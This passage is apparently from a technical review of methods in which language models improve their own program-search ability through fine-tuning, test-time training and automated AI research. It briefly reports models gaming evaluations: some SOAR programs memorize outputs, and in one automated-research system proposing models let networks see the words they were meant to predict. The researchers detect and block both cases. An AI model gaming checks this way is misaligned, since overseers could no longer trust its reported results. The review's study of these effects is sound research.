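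Refinement improved even more. When the untrained model wrote the first 3,000 programs, training the model that repaired them raised the share of development puzzles solved from 34.8% to 42.9%. Training a single model to both write and repair programs raised it to 44.4%.

### Gains by round and by model

Pourcel and colleagues ran four rounds of search and training on the development puzzles. These added 27 percentage points for the 7-billion-parameter model, 24 for the 14-billion, 20 for the 32-billion, 19 for the 72-billion, and 22 for Mistral Large (123 billion). In general, the smaller models started lower and gained more.

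Pourcel and colleagues say that the gains diminish over time, with no sign of unbounded improvement. They can't tell whether the limit is inherent or comes from their method. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the joint training experiment above, which amounts to one round, added nearly 10 points. If the first round of the main run added about as much, the next three added roughly 14 points in total, or about half as much per round.

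The SOAR paper identifies falling diversity as a likely reason that progress was not sustained. On puzzles that SOAR had solved, its programs became more alike with each round. On unsolved puzzles, diversity dropped after the first round and then held steady, evidently at too low a level to sustain progress. Relabelling probably can't fix this by itself, because it only provides new uses for programs that the model already writes and can't supply examples of the kinds it never produces, even when a puzzle requires one.

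The test puzzles measure improvement more cleanly because the model hadn't trained on them during these four rounds. The table shows the percentage of test puzzles solved, with up to 6,000 attempts per puzzle throughout.

| Model | Search alone | Trained on its own attempts | Trained on all five models' attempts | After two more rounds on the test puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 14.3 | 19.9 | 33.0 | 36.3 |
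| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 19.9 | 24.5 | 39.1 | 42.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 25.3 | 28.0 | 41.1 | 44.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 25.6 | 34.6 | 39.8 | 44.9 |
| Mistral Large 123B | 26.3 | 28.5 | 40.1 | 45.5 |

The last column contains SOAR's headline results, but the second and third columns matter most for self-improvement. Training on its own attempts took the 7-billion-parameter model from 14.3% to 19.9%, only about a quarter of its total gain. For Mistral Large the share was about an eighth. Most of the rest came from pooling the attempts of all five models. (The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because the pool also covered more rounds of search.)

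For the 7-billion-parameter model, this looks a lot like distillation, since four of the five models in the pool were larger. But that can't be the whole explanation, because Mistral Large, the biggest of the five and the best with search alone, still gained nearly 12 points from adding the others' programs. Pourcel and colleagues think that different models solve puzzles in complementary ways, so part of the benefit probably comes from variety. Treated as one system, the five models did improve by training on their own search, and they improved much more than a single model working alone.

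The final two rounds were a form of test-time training, using the test puzzles without their answers. SOAR selected programs by how well they fitted each puzzle's example pairs, relabelled them and trained again, which added 3 to 5 points. When all five models voted, with five times as many attempts, they solved 52% of the puzzles.

SOAR also compares fine-tuning with spending the same computation on search alone, which EvoTune does not. Pourcel and colleagues let a 7-billion-parameter model make 12,600 attempts per development puzzle without fine-tuning, to match the total computation of a first search, a round of fine-tuning and a second search. The fine-tuned model still did far better. Search alone had stopped improving after about 5,200 attempts, so the extra attempts helped little.

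Training takes little of SOAR's computation because it uses at most 100 examples for every 6,000 attempts. Pourcel and colleagues estimate its share at about 5%, but their formula counts one pass over the examples and they trained for three. The share is therefore probably closer to 15%, which is still little computation for the improvement.

Some programs measured the size of the input grid and returned a memorized output for that size. They fit the examples without implementing the rule, and they distorted the vote because they looked accurate. Checking whether a program's outputs appear literally in its code is enough to catch them.

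### Evolution Fine-Tuning and the Finch models

Each EvoTune model learns one task, and SOAR's models learn one type of puzzle. In *Evolution Fine-Tuning*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model could learn the general skill of improving programs, including knowing what to change and when to backtrack, and use it on unfamiliar problems.

Evolution Fine-Tuning uses search records from 371 optimization tasks, including contest programming, numerical routines, mathematical constructions and chip kernels. Each record covers one step of a search and contains the task, the parent program, a selection of earlier attempts with their scores and error messages, and the new program the model wrote in response. Removing broken or overlong records left 156,731 of the original 172,997.

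Even with a strong model, the new program was worse than its parent in 41.3% of the steps, better in 39.4% and equally good in 19.2%. Almost 60% of the records in the collection come from tasks that involve finding a formula to fit scientific data, so for the main training Lee and colleagues used only one of the three searches they had run on each task.

That training used 30,445 improving steps from 355 tasks. The model receives the same input it would have received during the search and learns to write the program that came next. On Erdős's minimum overlap problem, a number theory problem where lower scores are better, training an 8-billion-parameter model on only the improving steps lowered its score from 0.404 to 0.381. Training on all the steps raised it to 0.492, which is worse than no training. A plausible reason is that imitation treats every example as something to copy, including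 the mistakes.

The worsening steps are still useful if the training marks them as bad. In a second stage, Lee and colleagues used a preference method called KTO, which makes the improving steps more likely and the worsening ones less likely. The 8-billion-parameter model's average score on six programming contest problems rose from 24.6 to 37.3 out of 100, and the model beat the best human results on two problems about mathematical inequalities. However, its result on the Erdős problem got slightly worse.

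### Whose search Finch learned from

The trained models, called Finch, have between 2 and 9 billion parameters. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a 397-billion-parameter model, produced the records while running inside OpenEvolve, an open-source search system similar to AlphaEvolve. No Finch model contributed to the records, and the Qwen model was not trained on them. This is distillation from a much stronger teacher, and Lee and colleagues describe it as transferring discovery ability into smaller models.

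Their test of the transfer was fairly demanding. They put each Finch model and its untrained counterpart into the same search system, with 100 steps per problem, and compared the best scores on 22 problems held out of the training. They give an average gain of 10.22%, but this seems to describe only the largest model. On the ten problems that go into the averages of their main comparison, the gains were:

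| Model | Average gain over the untrained model |
|---|---|
| Finch-2B | 1.56% |
| Finch-4B | 3.40% |
| Finch-8B | 3.17% |
| Finch-9B | 10.24% |

Even the 10% depends heavily on one problem. Finch-9B improved by 65% at packing 26 circles into a square, but its median gain across the ten problems was only about 2%. The 65% is also less impressive than it sounds, because the sum of radii rose from the untrained model's 1.17 to only 1.94, while good systems reach about 2.636. Finch-4B's average combines a 74% gain on a database scheduling problem with a 62% loss on a problem about matrices. When percentages vary this much, their average is a poor guide to what to expect on a new problem.

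The results on the contest problems are better evidence of transfer. Finch-9B averaged 46.0 against 32.5 for its untrained counterpart, and Finch-4B averaged 32.0 against 14.5. Finch-8B barely improved before the preference training. Performance on held-out problems also rose by an average of 14.1% as Lee and colleagues increased the number of training tasks from 15 to 355.

One of the held-out problems, from a programming contest, closely resembles a problem in the full list of 371 tasks. But no Finch model gained more than 2% on it, so any overlap there had little effect on the averages. A more serious limitation is that the records and most of the tests used the same search system, OpenEvolve, so some of the improvement could come from familiarity with its prompts and the form of its feedback. Lee and colleagues raise this concern and suggest collecting records from several systems.

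Finch's advantage also shrank when both models could train on the problem itself, through reinforcement learning during the search. Finch-8B and its counterpart without the earlier training then reached the same scores on two circle packing problems and nearly the same score on the Erdős problem (0.380948 and 0.380956). Finch might still reach these scores sooner.

### Large Discovery Models

*Large Discovery Models* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes the most recent of these systems, which pairs a language model with a statistical model that predicts each candidate's score and how uncertain that prediction is. The search uses both to choose which candidates to put through resource-intensive tests. The paper also describes a "slow loop" that trains the language model on the records of many searches. In the experiments, however, a strong model ran the searches and a smaller open model,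 Qwen3.5-9B, was trained on the records, so this too is distillation.

One of the tasks was to improve the training program of a small language model. The score is the number of bits the small model needs per byte of text, so lower is better:

| Model proposing the changes | Without written reasoning | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | 0.9965 | 0.9825 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, fine-tuned | 0.9829 | 0.9788 |

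Having the untrained model reason about the state of the search before each proposal helped about as much as fine-tuning did. Using both was better than using either alone, and slightly better than a 30-billion-parameter model at 0.9801. However, fine-tuning added only 0.0037 when the model was already reasoning.

On a molecule design task, the student may have outperformed its teacher, DeepSeek V4 Flash. The student scored 26.7 and the teacher 24.5, compared with 16.5 for the untrained model (higher is better). The ranges of the student's and the teacher's results overlap, so the difference could be chance. But a student can in principle surpass its teacher, because it learns from a selection of the teacher's best-rated proposals, which are better than what the teacher would typically write. Such a student could become the next teacher, and repeated distillation would then start to resemble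 self-improvement, though Yu and colleagues did not try this.

The training also helped on new tasks. A model trained only on the molecule and training-program searches beat the untrained model at designing antibodies, and on four of five targets it did at least as well as a model trained on antibodies. The model seems to have learned something about how to search, as well as facts about particular designs.

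### Applying the four tests

| | EvoTune | SOAR | Evolution Fine-Tuning | Large Discovery Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the searching model get the training? | Yes | Yes, but most of the gain needed other models' attempts | No | No |
| Do the changed weights persist? | Only for one task | Yes, across puzzles | Yes, across problems | Yes, across tasks |
| Is the changed model better at searching? | Yes, on the task it trained on | Yes, on unseen puzzles | Yes on average, but unevenly | Yes |
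| Was there a second turn? | Yes, within one run | Yes, four rounds | No | No |

SOAR comes closest to passing all four, and it would pass even without the pooled data, but with much smaller gains. EvoTune completes several turns, but each run produces a model specialised for one problem. Nobody has shown that training a model on bin packing with EvoTune also makes it better at the travelling salesman problem.

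EvoTune and SOAR discard the trained weights after each round and fine-tune the original model again on a larger collection of attempts. This prevents the model from drifting further from its starting point each round, since such drift could reduce the variety of its programs. But the abilities the model gained in one round then help the next only if they led to better examples, and SOAR includes at most 100 examples per puzzle in the next training set. This may be another reason why SOAR's gains slowed.

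A turn takes far less work in EvoTune and SOAR than in AlphaEvolve, where the feedback takes months. An EvoTune turn consists of 3,200 outputs and a short fine-tuning run on a small model. SOAR needs up to 2.4 million attempts per turn because it works on 400 puzzles at once. Neither method requires training a new model from scratch, so slow turns don't limit them.

Lee and Yu's groups could test for self-improvement fairly easily with what they already have. They could let the trained student run the searches, train it on its own records, and see whether it improves again without the teacher. Or they could train the 397-billion-parameter model on its own records, which would be much more expensive but would show whether the method works without a stronger model to learn from.

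## ThetaEvolve and TTT-Discover: updating weights during the search

ThetaEvolve and TTT-Discover are forms of test-time training that update the model's weights after every batch of 512 attempts. Each update builds on the one before, whereas EvoTune goes back to the original weights for each round of training.

### One step of ThetaEvolve

*ThetaEvolve*, which appeared in November 2025, adds reinforcement learning to a search based on OpenEvolve. One step goes as follows:

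1. The system draws 32 parent programs from its database and builds a prompt around each one, with its score and some advice about the problem.
2. The model writes 16 responses to each prompt, or 512 in all. Each response should contain an edit to the parent program.
3. The system applies the edits and runs the new programs. A program that produces a valid solution gets the evaluator's score, and any other response gets a penalty.
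4. The training program adjusts the weights to make the higher-scoring responses more likely.
5. The new programs go into the database, and the updated model begins the next step.

The penalty is −0.4 if the response contains no edit, −0.3 if the edit changes nothing, −0.2 if the program crashes or runs out of time, and −0.1 if its solution breaks the rules, for example because two circles overlap. The −0.3 penalty also applies if the program matches one already in the database, ignoring comments. Otherwise the model could memorize one good program and earn the same reward each time it repeated it.

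The update uses a common method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares responses to the same prompt. If the 16 responses have rewards R₁ to R₁₆, with mean R̄ and standard deviation σ, each response gets an "advantage" of

A_i = (R_i − R̄)/σ

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely. The size of the change depends on the size of the advantage. Each update can change the probabilities only by a limited amount, which keeps training stable.

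Suppose a parent program scores 2.0 and the model writes only four responses. One raises the score to 2.1, one lowers it to 1.9, one produces overlapping circles and gets a reward of −0.1, and one changes nothing and gets −0.3. Their advantages are about 1.09, 0.91, −0.91 and −1.09. GRPO therefore encourages the edit that made the program worse almost as strongly as the one that improved it, because both scored far above the two failures. While failures are common, training mostly teaches the model to write programs that work. Small differences between good programs matter more once most responses are valid.

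### What training added on circle packing

The main test was to pack 26 circles into a unit square, starting from a program that scored 0.9598. ThetaEvolve ran the search three times for each setting, with two small open models:

| Model | Training during the search | Steps | Mean score | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | Yes | 200 | 2.3498 | 2.5225 |
| 1.5 billion parameters | No | 200 | 2.0265 | 2.1343 |
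| 1.5 billion parameters | No | 600 | 2.0991 | 2.2491 |
| 8 billion parameters | Yes | 65 | 2.6359840 | 2.6359857 |
| 8 billion parameters | No | 65 | 2.6354195 | 2.6359831 |
| 8 billion parameters | No | 100 | 2.6359541 | 2.6359834 |

Training clearly helped the smaller model. Its worst run with training reached 2.2382, almost as good as the best of the three runs that used a frozen model and three times as many attempts. But training takes about three times as much arithmetic as writing the responses, so 200 steps with training used about as much compute as 800 without. The frozen model would probably not have caught up in the 200 more steps needed to match that compute, since the previous 400 had added only 0.07 to its average.

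The 8-billion-parameter model had almost nothing left to gain from training. Its best scores with and without training differ by about 0.000002. The evaluator accepts overlaps of up to 0.000001, and shrinking all 26 radii by that amount to correct for this would lower the total by 0.000026, over ten times the difference. Both scores would still beat AlphaEvolve's original 2.63586 after this correction, so the larger model didn't need training to beat it.

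ThetaEvolve also set a record on the first autocorrelation inequality, where the goal is to find a function whose overlap with a shifted copy of itself has the lowest possible peak. But that run started from AlphaEvolve's best solution and did not train the model. The record is therefore evidence that a small model can refine a strong solution, but not evidence about whether updating weights helps.

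*ThetaEvolve* reports that training consistently beats search alone on the other problems. This holds for the best scores, but not for one of the averages. On a problem about matrices with large determinants, the smaller model averaged 0.481 after 100 steps with training and 0.492 after 300 steps without it.

### Checking whether the model learned to search

A higher score during training could come from a few lucky programs in the database, so ThetaEvolve also tested the trained model separately. The researchers took the 1.5-billion-parameter model's weights from step 150 of the best of three circle-packing runs, froze them, and used them in a new search. This search improved faster than the original training runs and ended with a better score than a search with the untrained model, though it didn't quite match the full run with training. Only the weights differed between the trained and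 untrained searches, so the comparison is good evidence that training made the model better at searching. It may overstate the typical improvement, however, because the checkpoint came from the best run.

The same checkpoint then produced much better average results than the untrained model on mathematical tasks it had not been trained on. These averages were often as good as those of models trained on the new tasks, though the best results improved only slightly. Even so, this transfer is surprising after training on a single problem, and EvoTune's experiments had left open whether it was possible.

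One control experiment trained the model without the evolving database, so every attempt had to improve the original program. This did much worse than ThetaEvolve, and worse even than searching with a frozen model. According to the paper, this is because a very good program is almost impossible to write in one attempt. If such a program takes ten successive improvements, and the model has a one-in-ten chance of making each, its chance of making all ten at once is one in ten billion. With a database, the model can find them one at a time in about a hundred attempts, and it gets useful rewards for training along the way.

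Another control tested whether the model had only learned to answer in the right format. It gave a reward of 1 to every response that contained a real change, even if the resulting program crashed or broke the rules. On the third autocorrelation inequality, where lower is better, this produced an average of 1.678, compared with 1.677 for a frozen model and 1.641 for normal training. Learning the format therefore doesn't explain the improvement. But because this control also rewarded programs that crashed, the model may still have gained from normal training largely by learning to write programs that run. That skill would help the search on other tasks too, but it is more basic than choosing which idea to try next.

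### TTT-Discover and the search for one best answer

Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, changed the aim of the training. Reinforcement learning normally raises a model's average reward, which suits a model that people will use many times. A search needs only one excellent solution, so the quality of the other attempts doesn't matter.

Suppose one model scores 0.9 on every attempt and another scores 1.0 once in a hundred attempts and zero otherwise. The first has a far higher average reward, and almost anyone would prefer it as an assistant. But in 25,600 attempts, the second would find about 256 solutions that score 1.0, while the first would find none. Training for the highest average could make a model like the second more reliable but less useful for discovery.

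TTT-Discover appeared in January 2026 and uses gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI with about 120 billion parameters. At each step it picks eight earlier solutions and makes 64 attempts to improve each one. It scores and stores all 512 attempts, then updates the weights once. Training changes only a small set of added weights, called a LoRA adapter, and leaves the original weights unchanged. After 50 steps, or 25,600 attempts, the system returns the best solution it has found. A run costs about $500, or two cents per attempt.

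### The entropic objective

TTT-Discover replaces the average reward with an "entropic" objective that favours the best attempts:

J = log E[e^(βR)]

Here E is the average over the model's attempts from one starting solution, R is the reward, and β is a positive number that controls how strongly the objective favours high rewards. As β approaches zero, maximizing J becomes the same as maximizing the average reward, while a larger β makes J depend more on the best attempt.

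In the update, each attempt gets a weight equal to its own e^(βR) divided by the average of e^(βR) over the group. Training makes attempts with a weight above 1 more likely and those with a weight below 1 less likely. With two attempts that score 0.5 and 1.0, the weights are:

| β | Attempt scoring 0.5 | Attempt scoring 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.54 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 1.99 |

At β = 2, for example, e^(βR) is 2.72 for the worse attempt and 7.39 for the better one. Dividing each by their average, 5.05, gives the weights in the table. At β = 10, almost all the weight goes to the better attempt.

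The difference from GRPO is easier to see with a third attempt that scores 0.9. GRPO gives the three attempts advantages of about −1.39, 0.46 and 0.93 in order of score, so it encourages the 0.9 as well as the 1.0. With β = 10, the entropic weights minus 1 are −0.99, −0.20 and 1.18. Training now makes the 0.9 attempt less likely, even though it is nearly as good as the best. (TTT-Discover actually compares each attempt with the average of the others, which changes these numbers but not their signs.)

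No single β suits a whole run. A large value makes early training unstable, because one lucky attempt can dominate the update. A small value barely distinguishes between attempts late in the run, when their scores are almost the same. TTT-Discover therefore sets β separately for each starting solution, so that the weights are always as concentrated, by a standard statistical measure, as they would be if half the attempts shared all the weight equally. It also penalises the model for drifting too far from its original behaviour.

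### Choosing where to start

The system also has to decide which earlier solutions to build on. To avoid getting stuck on one idea, TTT-Discover gives each stored solution s a score:

Q(s) + c × P(s) × √(1 + T)/(1 + n(s))

Q(s) is the best reward among the solutions already built from s, or the reward of s itself if the system hasn't tried to improve it. P(s) is larger for solutions that rank higher in the database. T is the total number of times the system has chosen a starting point, and n(s) counts the times it chose s or one of its descendants. The constant c sets the balance between the two terms and adjusts for the range of rewards. The second term is large for a high-ranking solution that the system has rarely tried, and it shrinks with each attempt.

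This adapts PUCT, a rule that Google DeepMind's Go programs used to decide which moves to examine. PUCT normally sets Q to the average result of a choice, but Yuksekgonul and colleagues set it to the maximum, for the same reason they changed the training objective.

### Results with the same number of attempts

For a baseline, Yuksekgonul and colleagues let the original gpt-oss-120b make 25,600 independent attempts at each problem and kept the best. They also compared their results with AlphaEvolve's on three mathematical problems:

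| Problem | AlphaEvolve | Best of 25,600 | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős's minimum overlap (lower is better) | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.50317 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher is better) | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |

TTT-Discover set new records on the first two. But on the Erdős problem, the baseline, which used no training or search strategy, also beat AlphaEvolve and achieved more than a third of TTT-Discover's improvement. AlphaEvolve used the older Gemini 2.0 models, so part of the progress probably comes from a better base model. The baseline did much worse on the autocorrelation inequalities.

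With Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, TTT-Discover scored 1.50525 on the first inequality, while ThetaEvolve scored 1.50681 when it started without AlphaEvolve's solution. This is some evidence that the new objective and starting rule help, since TTT-Discover made fewer attempts and used a model reportedly weaker than ThetaEvolve's. On packing 26 circles, TTT-Discover only matched the existing record.

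The improvements were larger on a kernel called TriMul, which AlphaFold, a system for predicting protein structures, uses heavily. The table gives running times in microseconds:

| Chip | Best human kernel | Best of 25,600 | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,371 | 5,390 | 1,161 |
| Nvidia A100 | 4,532 | 9,220 | 2,198 |
| Nvidia B200 | 1,039 | 3,255 | 914 |
| AMD MI300X | 2,516 | 4,902 | 1,556 |

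TTT-Discover timed kernels only on the H100 during training, but the results were also good on the other chips. Organizers of the competition that TriMul came from reviewed the TriMul kernel and found that it used a similar strategy to the best human kernels but executed it better. They also warned that it stores some numbers at reduced precision, which the rules allowed but which could cause errors in real use. On another kernel, used for attention in language models, TTT-Discover did not significantly beat the best human entry.

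### How much the weight updates contributed

TTT-Discover differs from its baseline in two ways, because it both trains the model and builds on earlier solutions. Yuksekgonul and colleagues separated these effects on the H100 version of TriMul. The times below come from their own timing system, so they differ slightly from those above:

| | Always starts from scratch | Builds on earlier solutions |
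|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 5,352 | 2,061 |
| Model trained during the search | 5,274 | 1,203 |

Training alone achieved almost nothing, as in ThetaEvolve's control without a database. Building on earlier solutions cut the time by more than 60%, and adding training cut it by a further 42%. The benefit of training depended heavily on the objective, since training for the average reward reached only 1,986, little better than no training. These figures come from single runs, but most of the differences are large.

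It is less clear that a well-designed search needs weight updates. In *HARNESSTTT*, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026) collected results from many discovery systems, including SimpleTES, which they describe as keeping its model fixed. They list SimpleTES with gpt-oss-120b, the model that TTT-Discover trains. It did better than TTT-Discover on six of the seven tasks with figures for both, including the Erdős problem (0.380868) and TriMul. The two systems' budgets weren't matched, so SimpleTES may have used more computation. Still, the comparison means that TTT-Discover's records alone can't show that training is necessary to reach this level. Other systems have since passed both of TTT-Discover's mathematical records.

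### What happens to the adapted weights

TTT-Discover returns a solution and doesn't use the trained weights again. Yuksekgonul and colleagues call the model "merely a means towards this end" and say that there is no separate deployment phase. They don't explicitly say that they delete the weights, but the algorithm doesn't carry them over to the next problem, and no reported experiment tests whether they would help there.

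This is a reasonable choice for TTT-Discover's purpose. A model trained for 50 steps to favor its most successful approach to one kernel may be worse at everything else, and the objective does not penalize this. For self-improvement, though, the choice is a drawback. TTT-Discover completes many short turns within a run, since the updated model makes the next 512 attempts, but the gains end with the run.

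ThetaEvolve's checkpoint experiment suggests that this waste might be avoidable, because the model searched better on unfamiliar problems when the researchers kept its trained weights. *ThetaEvolve* proposes training on several problems at once and possibly making such searches part of a model's general training. The obvious experiment is to carry the same weights through a long series of problems, training on each, and check whether each new search is faster than it would have been with the original model. The ThetaEvolve experiments didn't test this, because they trained the checkpoint on one problem and froze it for the later searches.

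### Training an adviser instead of the programmer

A failed attempt doesn't show whether the idea or the code was bad. If a model is trained on its complete programs, a programming mistake can therefore make the model less likely to suggest a good idea again. Several later systems instead train a small model to suggest what to change and use a stronger model with fixed weights to write the code.

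*PACEvolve++* (Yan, Peng and colleagues, 2026) used this arrangement for problems that are slow to evaluate. In one task, improving a recommendation model, each candidate may take up to 20 minutes to train and test. A batch of 512 could take 170 hours of machine time, so the adviser has to learn from far fewer attempts. The advisers had 4 or 8 billion parameters, and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the code.

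They also found problems with both earlier training objectives late in a search, when most attempts make small changes to an already good program. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so rewards of 0.900 and 0.901 produce the same advantages as rewards of 0.5 and 1.0. If the difference is only measurement noise, the model still gets a full-sized update. The entropic objective put too much weight on a few high scores and was the least stable of the methods they tried.

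PACEvolve++ starts by comparing each attempt with the group's average, then gradually shifts to measuring how much the attempt raises the best score in small subsets of the group. It still rescales the results, but skips the update if they barely differ. PACEvolve++ found better solutions than the other methods on the recommendation task and predicting the effects of protein mutations. On a third task, distributing work among chips, an untrained adviser reached the same near-optimal result but needed twice as many attempts.

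Jiang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving in Thought Space*, combined an adviser with TTT-Discover's objective and starting rule. In their system, Guidance-TTT, a model with 8 or 14 billion parameters proposes changes in ordinary language, and the much larger GLM-5.2 carries them out. On a task that involves packing irregular pieces, the results with the 8-billion-parameter adviser were:

- 91.89 with a trained adviser
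- 84.85 with an untrained adviser
- 41.63 when the small model learned to write the programs itself, without GLM-5.2.

Training the adviser added about 7 points here. Replacing GLM-5.2 with gpt-oss-120b as the programmer lowered the score by nearly 9, so the choice of frozen model mattered at least as much. On TriMul, training the adviser shortened the running time by only 2.5%.

Jiang and colleagues also report a large cost saving. With gpt-oss-120b writing the code, Guidance-TTT scored 83.19 on the packing task for about $120, while TTT-Discover scored 83.72 for about $283. Guidance-TTT cost less overall because it made only 3,840 attempts, compared with TTT-Discover's 25,600, although each attempt cost nearly three times as much. TTT-Discover might have reached a similar score before the end of its run, so a fair test would compare their scores at equal cost.

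### Training a model to design scaffolds

HarnessTTT trains a model to design the scaffold for a whole series of attempts, rather than suggest one change to a program. The model can rewrite the instructions, create new tools and decide when to restart a stalled search. Another model, whose weights stay fixed, then searches for solutions with this scaffold. The best score from that search determines the trained model's reward.

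In the main experiments, Ma and colleagues used Qwen3.5-9B for the search and trained an adapter for the designer. Each run had 20 rounds of 32 scaffolds, and each scaffold allowed up to 20 tests of candidate solutions. On packing 26 circles, the search scored 1.478 with the original scaffold. Letting an untrained designer revise the scaffold raised the score to 2.370, and training the designer raised it to 2.636, which matches the best known result to six decimal places. The trained designer also did better than the untrained one on ten of the other twelve tasks.

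Ma and colleagues also compared three ways to use the results of a search. With the same number of model runs on two mathematical problems, training the designer worked better than training the model that searches or giving an untrained designer more information in its prompt. This result is interesting because a good scaffold can improve many later attempts at once. But they ran each setting only once per problem, and they trained the searching model with a much smaller version of TTT-Discover's method.

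A scaffold is text and code, so another model can use it. Ma and colleagues gave the scaffolds developed with Qwen3.5-9B to five other models, and the models' average scores rose by 1.2 to 13.4 points. GPT-5.5 matched or beat the best reported results on nine of fourteen tasks using scaffolds from either the 9-billion-parameter model or a 27-billion-parameter one. Some of that success must come from GPT-5.5 itself and its additional search.

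Scaffolds therefore avoid one weakness of TTT-Discover, because they can remain useful after the training run ends. The designer learns while the models that use its scaffolds stay the same, but these experiments don't test whether a designer trained on one problem produces better scaffolds for the next.

### Evolving prompts while training a general model

Evolution can also help train a model for general use. *Evolutionary System Prompt Learning for Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, 2026) presents E-SPL, a method that evolves a model's system prompts while training its weights. System prompts are the standing instructions that a model receives before each question.

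At every step, the model tries to solve the same problems under several system prompts. Reinforcement learning compares each attempt with the average for its own prompt, so the model gets no credit just for receiving better instructions. The method then ranks the prompts by their results and updates a rating for each, like a chess rating, because the model keeps changing and raw scores from different steps are hard to compare. A copy of the model reviews the attempts made under the winning prompt and adds lessons from them to the prompt, such as a common mistake to avoid. Sometimes it also combines the strengths of several prompts.

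The tests used problems from outside the training set, and the table shows the percentage solved:

| Test | RL alone | RL with evolving prompts |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, a mathematics competition | 56.3 | 60.6 |
| HMMT 2025, a mathematics competition | 50.0 | 52.7 |
| BeyondAIME, after training on easier problems | 38.8 | 45.1 |
| Answering questions with a search engine | 44.2 | 48.6 |

The mathematics tests used DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 671 billion parameters, and the last test used gpt-oss-120b. Both are much larger than the models in most of the other experiments with weight updates. E-SPL also did better than evolving the prompts without training, so prompt evolution and training seem to complement each other.

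E-SPL is closer than TTT-Discover to producing a generally better model, because it trains on many problems and measures success on new ones. Its reinforcement learning makes the trained model better at solving problems under the evolved prompts, but doesn't update the reference model, which is the copy that edits those prompts.

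## AI systems that search for better ways to train models

Several groups have used language models to search for new training algorithms, data recipes and model architectures (network designs). Unlike faster kernels, these discoveries can change what a model learns. Developers can also reuse them for later models, which they can't do with weights adapted to one problem. Each test requires training a model, so most of these searches use models far smaller than the ones people rely on.

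### Turning ideas into experiments

In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system that takes an idea written in ordinary language and runs it as an experiment. A coding model writes ten versions of the code change in parallel and has up to two chances to repair any version that doesn't fit the existing code. The first version that fits runs on a cluster of GPUs, and the result goes back to the model that proposed the idea.

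They set up two research environments:

- In the pre-training environment, the goal was to speed up the initial training of a small GPT-2-style language model with 124 million parameters. The final measure was the time eight H100 chips needed to bring the model's prediction error, or loss, down to 3.28. During the search, every candidate trained for 25 minutes and scored 1/loss, so that all the experiments took the same time.
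- In the post-training environment, the goal was to improve on GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that ThetaEvolve uses, when teaching a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems. The score was the best accuracy on a set of validation problems within a fixed training time.

During development, the models that proposed changes several times altered the network's attention mechanism so that the network had access to the words it was supposed to predict. In response, Si and colleagues tested every network with a function that reveals one word fragment at a time.

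In the first round of the search, the model proposes a batch of 80 ideas for pre-training or 50 for post-training. For one part of each later batch, the model receives earlier ideas that beat the baseline and instructions to propose variants that combine their strengths. For the rest, it receives a random sample of earlier ideas and instructions to propose something completely different. The two parts start out equal in size, then the share of variants grows.

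After ten rounds, the best results were:

| | Baseline | Search | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training accuracy (higher is better) | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| Pre-training time (lower is better) | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

Claude 4.5 Sonnet produced the post-training result. In the second round, it found that a simpler algorithm than GRPO worked better in this setup, and then it tuned that algorithm's settings. The human result is the best from a Stanford course that gave students the same task. The search's reported score comes from the same validation problems used to pick the best of its 500 ideas, so its 0.6-point lead over the students means little. The 21-point gain over the baseline is much too large for this selection to explain.

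On pre-training, Claude 4.5 Opus nearly halved the time by combining several architectural changes with tuning. People competing on a public leaderboard had made the same training about 17 times as fast, though they had much longer and could build on each other's work. The search therefore missed most of the available improvement.

Only Opus kept finding better ideas with more rounds of searching, while Sonnet and GPT-5 levelled off early.

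### Training the model that proposes ideas

Si and colleagues also tried to train the proposing model on the results of its experiments. They used GRPO on the open model Qwen3-30B. The reward was the experimental score, or zero if an idea's code failed. A single batch of pre-training ideas ran on 1,024 GPUs at once.

The ideas improved on average, but the best score in each round went up and down with no clear trend. In the post-training environment, average accuracy rose from 25.3% to 34.3% over 40 rounds of training. In pre-training, the average reward rose from 0.194 to 0.246 over 68 rounds.

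This happened because the model learned to repeat itself. At the start, 51 of its 128 pre-training ideas were one of two easy changes: swapping one standard normalization step for another, or averaging the weights from several points in training. By the end, 119 of 128 were. The model's reasoning also became shorter, probably because long reasoning often led to complicated ideas whose code failed. Repeating easy ideas raised the average but led to no new discoveries. TTT-Discover, published the same month, addresses this problem with its entropic objective.

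Si and colleagues also had no database of improved programs to build on, so each idea was a change to the original code. ThetaEvolve and TTT-Discover gained little from training in this setup. Si and colleagues tried adding earlier results to the prompt and penalizing similar ideas, but stopped after seeing no clear benefit in the first few rounds.

In the post-training experiment, the researchers used GRPO to train a model whose task was to improve GRPO. They never used any of the improved algorithms to train that model, which would have been an unusually direct form of self-improvement.

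### ASI-Evolve's new architectures

Xu, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *ASI-Evolve*, searched for improvements in architectures, data and learning algorithms. Their system adds a library of notes from human research to the usual evolutionary search. For the architecture search, this library held 150 notes drawn from 100 papers. The system also adds a model that reads the full logs of each experiment and writes a short report for later rounds.

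The architecture task was to improve linear attention. Standard attention compares each piece of text with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. Linear attention keeps a compressed memory instead, so the work only doubles, but the quality is usually somewhat lower. The baseline was DeltaNet, a linear attention architecture designed by people.

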